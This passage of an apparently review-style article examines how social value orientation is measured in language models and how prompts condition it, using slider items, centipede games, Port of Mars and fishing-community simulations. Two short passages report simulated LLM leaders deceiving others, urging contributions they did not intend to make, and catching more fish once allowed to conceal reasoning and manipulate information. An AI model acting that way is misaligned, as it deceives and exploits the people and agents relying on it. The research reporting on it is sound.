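This makes it harder to dismiss the choices as unrelated responses to separate prompts, but it still doesn't give a single weight on others' payoffs. Without any push, the model gave away nearly half in one game but invested only a sixth in the trust game, even though money sent in a trust game usually grows before the recipient gets it. A concern for equality could explain part of the difference. If transfers tripled and the recipient started with nothing, someone who wanted equal payoffs and expected nothing back would invest 25%.

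On the setting-specific reading, a score may change with the system prompt and the role it assigns, because both are part of the setting. The order of the nine options usually isn't, unless the assistant will always see its options in the same order. A company also wouldn't expect to control whether a prompt says "BTC" or "Bitcoin". A score should stay stable under changes like these last two before anyone uses it to describe behaviour, even in a single setting.

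*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) shows how a researcher might build this into the estimate. It fits weights on altruism and inequality separately for each model and persona, using both simple allocations and games. The same fit estimates how closely choices follow the values of the options and how often the model lapses, meaning that it answers without regard to those values. Some allocations leave the chooser ahead and others leave it behind, and both kinds inform the weights on altruism and inequality. If the fit treats lapses as spread evenly over the options, it would need an extra term for position, because the lapses of a model that favours the first option would tend towards that option.

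The main test of a setting-specific score is whether it predicts choices that weren't used to calculate it. Saponara and colleagues tested this by comparing scores with play in the centipede games under the same prompts. They found no relationship, though with only eight models. The models did change their play when told which orientation to act on, so play in the games can reflect such differences. A stronger test would shuffle the options each time, fit a weight to half of a model's choices under one system prompt, and use it to predict the other half. The weight would have to predict those choices better than two simpler assumptions, that the model always splits equally and that it always picks the same position in the list.

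## Telling a language model which orientation to have

Conditioning means telling a language model, in its prompt, which orientation to act on. The researcher chooses the angle and tests whether the model's choices follow it. A model can pass this test even if its own slider score changes whenever someone reverses the options. Researchers mostly use conditioning to make simulated groups as varied as groups of people, or to give an assistant the values its job calls for.

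### Scoring models against an assigned value

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Value Alignment Evaluation for Large Language Models*, argued that a nurse should put patients first, while a lawyer should favour the client. They tested GPT-4, ChatGPT, GPT-3.5, Claude and four open models with 13 billion parameters (LLaMA, Alpaca, Vicuna and Koala). Each model described a person with an altruistic, prosocial, individualistic or "hyper-competitive" value system, then answered the six slider items while pretending to be that person. In some runs it also wrote itself a goal for the task before answering.

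The researchers gave each model a mark of 60 minus the distance in degrees between its slider score and a target. The targets for prosocial and individualistic were the ideal ring angles, 45° and 0°, which slider scores can reach. For altruistic and competitive, the researchers used the slider's type boundaries, because most models couldn't reach the "perfect" values. The table shows the marks for a chooser that follows each value without error and for one that ignores the instruction and always makes the two payoffs as equal as possible. (The marks are calculated from the published items.)

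| Assigned value | Target | Slider score if followed perfectly | Mark if followed perfectly | Mark for equal payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 57.15° | 61.39° | 55.8 | 40.3 |
| Prosocial | 45° | 37.09° to 52.91° | 52.1 to 60 | 52.5 |
| Individualistic | 0° | −7.82° to 7.82° | 52.2 to 60 | 22.5 |
| Competitive | −12.04° | −16.26° | 55.8 | 10.5 |

A boundary makes a poor target because it is halfway between two ideal scores. A joint-gain maximiser with a score of 52.91° is as close to the boundary at 57.15° as a perfect altruist is, so both get a mark of 55.8 for altruism. Likewise, an individualist who gives the other person as little as possible on item 1 gets the same mark for competitiveness as a perfect competitor.

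GPT-4 came closest to the targets on all four values, and Claude came second. The models generally did better with prosocial and altruistic values than with individualistic and competitive ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training to avoid harmful text makes selfish roles harder to play. But a model that always equalised the payoffs would show the same pattern without responding to the instruction. Comparing each mark with the one the same model gets with no assigned value would show how much difference the instruction made.

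Elsewhere, Zhang and colleagues say that the models were weak at altruism, and they attribute this to poor planning and reasoning. There they compare the models with "perfect" scores from a diagram of the ring, but don't list the numbers. If the perfect scores were 90° for altruism and −45° for competition, no set of slider answers could reach either. A flawless altruist would miss by 28.6° and a flawless competitor by 28.7°. The choice of target could also explain why altruism looks strong in one comparison and weak in the other, since a model that scored 45° would be 12° from the altruism boundary but 45° from the ideal direction.

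Some failures had little to do with values. In a sample conversation, a model playing an altruist faced the item where its own payoff is always 85, and chose 85 for itself and 50 for the other person. It explained that it was giving 85 to the other person and keeping 50, so it had mixed up the two payoffs. The choice made no sense even under that misreading, because the other person would get 85 whatever the model picked, and it could have kept 85 too.

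### Human answers as instructions

Saponara and colleagues based their prompts on real people instead of ideal types. They used 56 different sets of slider answers from the people who had played the two centipede games. For each set, the prompt listed the nine options on every item, the option chosen, the resulting score and the type. They told the model that these choices reflected its preferences and that it had to act accordingly. In a second version, they asked the model to predict what a participant with those answers would do.

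The researchers measured the model's probability of taking at each turn, then averaged these probabilities across the 56 sets, giving more weight to sets that more people had chosen. The error is the average gap between the resulting probabilities and the rates at which people took. Conditioning reduced the average error from 0.32 to 0.24 in the zero-end game and from 0.46 to 0.28 in the fair-end game. Each model's error fell by an average of 25% in the first game and 36% in the second.

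In the zero-end game, an agent that flips a coin at every turn came closer to human play than every conditioned model except the larger Qwen model and GPT-5.4 Mini. In the fair-end game, five of the eight models did better than the coin. The coin does well because people's choices at a given turn are often divided. If half the people take, the coin has no error at that turn, while a model that always takes has an error of 0.5. A prompt that made a model less certain could therefore reduce its error without giving it any orientation.

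Saponara and colleagues checked for this by fitting a curve to each turn that predicts the chance of taking from the slider score in the prompt. The table shows that chance for two common scores, calculated from their published coefficients.

| Turn | Zero-end, told 7.82° | Zero-end, told 37.09° | Fair-end, told 7.82° | Fair-end, told 37.09° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 14% | 26% | 12% |
| 2 | 55% | 36% | 52% | 24% |
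| 3 | 74% | 50% | 70% | 35% |
| 4 | 64% | 58% | 54% | 39% |
| 5 | 85% | 76% | 75% | 44% |
| 6 | 90% | 93% | 54% | 33% |

The instruction shifted the models' choices in the expected direction on 11 of the 12 turns. The exception is the last turn of the zero-end game, where passing leaves both players with nothing, so a prosocial player has even more reason to take.

On the last turn of the fair-end game, the models' choices only loosely matched the weights implied by their scores. A linear chooser passes there only if w, the weight it puts on the other player's payoff, is above 0.5. A score of 7.82° implies a weight of at most 0.41, yet on the fitted curve models with this score pass 46% of the time. That figure pools all eight models, so each model may have sometimes passed and sometimes taken, or some may have always passed while others always took. Reciprocity might also have affected their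 choices.

A model can also match human play closely without understanding the game well. GPT-5.4 Mini had the lowest error in the fair-end game, about 0.1, but it almost always wrongly answered the comprehension question about what the second player receives if the first player takes on turn 3.

The error also compares group averages, which can be right even when the individual predictions are wrong. Suppose there are equal numbers of people with low and high slider scores, and that low scorers take 55% of the time and high scorers 45%. A model that always takes when given a low score and never takes when given a high one would match the overall average of 50%, but the difference between its low and high scorers would be 100 percentage points instead of 10. To rule this out, researchers would need to compare how steeply behaviour changes with the score in models and in people.

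### Which part of the prompt works?

The prompt gives the model three descriptions of the same person: the six choices, the score and the type. Their effects can't be separated, because they always agree. A model could work out a trade-off from the choices, or it could respond only to the word "prosocial".

The existing data could partly test how much the label matters. Answers that score 21° and 24° are nearly the same, but the first are labelled "individualistic" and the second "prosocial". If the label accounts for most of the effect, the chance of taking should drop suddenly at 22.45°, where the label changes, and hardly change on either side. The researchers' smooth curves would hide such a jump. A new experiment could go further by giving only one of the three descriptions, or by attaching the wrong label to a set of choices.

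Describing an orientation in words, without giving an angle, can have a large effect on how a language model plays. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (Slumbers, Leibo and Janssen, 2025) describes a game in which five players, all run by Gemini 1.5 Flash, live in a settlement on Mars called Port of Mars. Each player has ten coins a round to spend on earning points or on maintaining the port, whose health falls by 25 every round. If the port's health reaches zero, everyone loses. Otherwise, the player with the most points wins. Players whose prompts called them selfish, self-centred, uncooperative and Machiavellian spent an average of 8.3 coins per game on the port, while those described as altruistic, generous and empathetic spent 40.8.

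Results from the same game show that a model can exaggerate differences between people. Slumbers and colleagues also gave the model descriptions of four cultural outlooks from an earlier experiment with human players. The two community-minded groups of simulated players spent 32 and 34 on the port, about twice as much as the two individualist groups (13 and 17). Among people, all four groups spent between 47 and 53, with no significant differences. The simulated groups did match the human ranking for how often players used "dirty cards", which earn points by damaging the port. These outlooks aren't SVO types, but the result is a reason not to assume that a described trait affects a model and people equally.

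### An angle with the wrong boundaries

In their main experiment, Slumbers and colleagues gave the five players angles of −15°, 0°, 15°, 30° and 60°. The prompt defines the angle as the ratio of the values a player places on their own and others' outcomes, which describes a preference angle. But it then lists the slider's boundaries for the four types, which apply to slider scores, so the prompt gives the same number two incompatible meanings.

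For the middle three players, both readings lead to the same type. For the other two, they lead to different types and different choices:

- **−15°** is individualistic as a preference angle and competitive as a slider score. Offered the chance to pay 10 points to take 30 from a rival, a linear chooser with this preference angle would refuse, because its weight of −0.27 makes the rival's loss worth only 8 points to it. A competitive one, with a weight below −0.43, would accept.
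- **60°** is prosocial as a preference angle and altruistic as a slider score. A linear chooser with this preference angle, and so a weight of 1.73, wouldn't give up 20 points to bring someone else 10. An altruistic one, with a weight above 2.33, would.

In the sample outputs, the model used the boundaries to classify the players, with one reasoning that −15° made it competitive and another that 60° made it altruistic. The −15° player spent about 3 coins a round on the port, used dirty cards 60% of the time and averaged 10 points. The 60° player spent about 7 coins, used dirty cards 20% of the time and averaged 4 points. The model treated the two players very differently, but these results can't show how an agent with a weight of −0.27 or 1.73 behaves.

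The prompt also told all the players, including the altruist, that their job was to earn more points than the others. That aim is competitive, so it contradicted the 60° player's assigned orientation.

Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, used a similar prompt for the leaders of a simulated fishing community. They drew each leader's angle at random from the range for its type, which was 57.15° to 90° for altruists and −45° to −12.04° for competitors. About 87% of each range lies beyond the most extreme scores possible on the slider, 61.39° and −16.26°. The ranges also don't fully match the types if the numbers are read as preference angles. On the slider, a linear chooser is classified as altruistic only above 66.8° and as competitive only below −23.2°, so about 29% of the "altruists" would be classified as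 prosocial and 34% of the "competitors" as individualistic.

This may have made little difference to the leaders' behaviour, because the prompt also named the leader's type and described each type in a sentence. The angle might even have had no effect. The angles varied within each type, so the researchers could test this by checking whether prosocial leaders at 25° fished more than those at 55°.

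### Fishing leaders

The lake holds 100 tons of fish. After each harvest, the remaining stock multiplies by a random factor between one and three, up to that limit. With average growth, eight agents can take 6.25 tons each from a full lake without reducing the next round's stock. The table shows how much leaders caught per round when the same leader stayed in charge throughout and the prompt asked everyone to be honest.

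| Leader's type | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 3.0 | 2.1 | 4.3 |
| Prosocial | 4.9 | 3.9 | 5.1 |
| Individualistic | 9.1 | 9.2 | 5.4 |
| Competitive | 34.7 | 49.0 | 64.5 |

The types ranked in the expected order in all three models, but the gaps between them varied. Gemini's individualistic leaders caught hardly more than its prosocial ones. This could be selfish planning, since an agent that cares only about its own catch still benefits if the lake survives. When Faulkner and colleagues replaced the request for honesty with permission to conceal reasoning and manipulate information, the individualistic leaders' catch rose from 5.4 to 15.3 tons. The described orientation hadn't changed, so it didn't determine the behaviour by itself.

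The two simulations gave conflicting results about who makes a good leader. In the eight-agent fishing groups, the lake never lasted all six rounds under a permanent competitive leader, while in Port of Mars, groups survived least often when the 30° or 60° player led. The difference may come from who else was in the group. The Port of Mars groups always contained the same five orientations, and only the leader varied. Some of the selfish leaders urged the others to protect the port while planning to contribute very little. In the fishing groups with a permanent leader, only the leader had an assigned orientation, so making the leader competitive also added an agent that took a third or more of the lake's fish in one harvest.

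The same problem affects the main finding of Faulkner and colleagues, that groups with elected leaders caught 55% more fish and lasted 129% longer than groups without leaders. The groups that held elections included four candidates with assigned orientations, while the leaderless groups had no such members. Most of these candidates were prosocial or altruistic in some versions but not in others. Some of the benefit may have come from candidates who fished less, regardless of who won.

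### Putting the weight in a formula

A researcher can avoid the ambiguity of labels and angles by giving the agent a numerical weight to use in its calculations. Cui and Lin (2026), in *Distilling Bayesian Belief States into Language Models for Auditable Negotiation*, built an agent for a game in which two campers divide three packages of food, three of water and three of firewood. Each camper privately values one item at 5 points a package, another at 4 and the third at 3. The agent estimates the other camper's priorities from the conversation and scores every possible division as its own points plus λ times the points it expects the other camper to get, so λ is the altruism weight w.

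Suppose the agent values food most and firewood least, and knows that the other camper's priorities are the reverse. Its preferred division depends on w:

- Below 0.6, it keeps all nine packages.
- Between 0.6 and 1, it gives away the firewood.
- Between 1 and 1.67, it gives away the firewood and the water.
- Above 1.67, it gives away everything.

The slider classifies a linear chooser with any weight from 0.41 to 2.33 as prosocial, so this label covers all four divisions. With a formula, a researcher can vary the weight and the wording of the prompt independently to find out what each contributes.

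The formula's scale can also affect the agent's decisions. Cui and Lin point out that their λ is an exchange rate with no upper limit, whereas another kind of formula divides a fixed total weight between the two people. With λ at one, their formula adds up both people's points, while the fixed-weight formula averages them. Both rank the divisions identically, but an 8-point gap in the sum is a 4-point gap in the average. If the agent accepted any offer within 5 points of the best division, it would reject an offer with that gap under the sum and accept it under the average, despite having the same orientation. Cui and Lin keep λ at one in their main experiments. They vary it with SVO only as a supplementary check and don't claim that this improves the agent's performance.

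A weight in a formula controls behaviour only if the formula determines the action. Cui and Lin also trained a smaller language model to imitate the agent by stating its beliefs about the other camper and then acting. On 181 turns where they could compare the model's action with the one the formula recommended given those beliefs, the two matched only 42% of the time. Even when the model's best guess about the other camper's priorities was right, its action differed from the recommended one on 67 of 116 turns.

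### Acting out a preference

When conditioning works, it shows that a model can turn a description of someone's preferences into roughly suitable choices. This ability is useful for simulating people, and Saponara and colleagues argue that it doesn't depend on the model having stable social preferences of its own. In Port of Mars, the same Gemini model played the competitor, the altruist and the three players in between, and wrote all five parts of each planning meeting in a single pass. Since it followed five orientations at once, its following any one of them isn't evidence that it has that orientation.

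More precise instructions don't help reveal a preference either. If a prompt instructs a model to give a stranger's payoff half the weight of its own, and the model then makes every choice correctly, it has shown that it can do the arithmetic, which a system with no preferences could also do.

Failures to follow an instruction might be better evidence of a model's own tendencies. The small Llama model discussed earlier still gave away 22% of the money when told to be selfish. Slumbers and colleagues found that 81% of their Martian settlements survived, more than in recent experiments with people. They suggest that the model may have a prosocial tendency that the prompts couldn't fully override. They also suggest that regular meetings may have helped, and survival fell to 71% without them. Misreading the payoffs or rules could produce similar failures. A researcher could distinguish these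 explanations by assigning orientations all the way round the circle and testing each on simple choices with known cut-offs. Misunderstandings should produce errors in many directions, whereas a prosocial tendency should make the model too generous under nearly every instruction.
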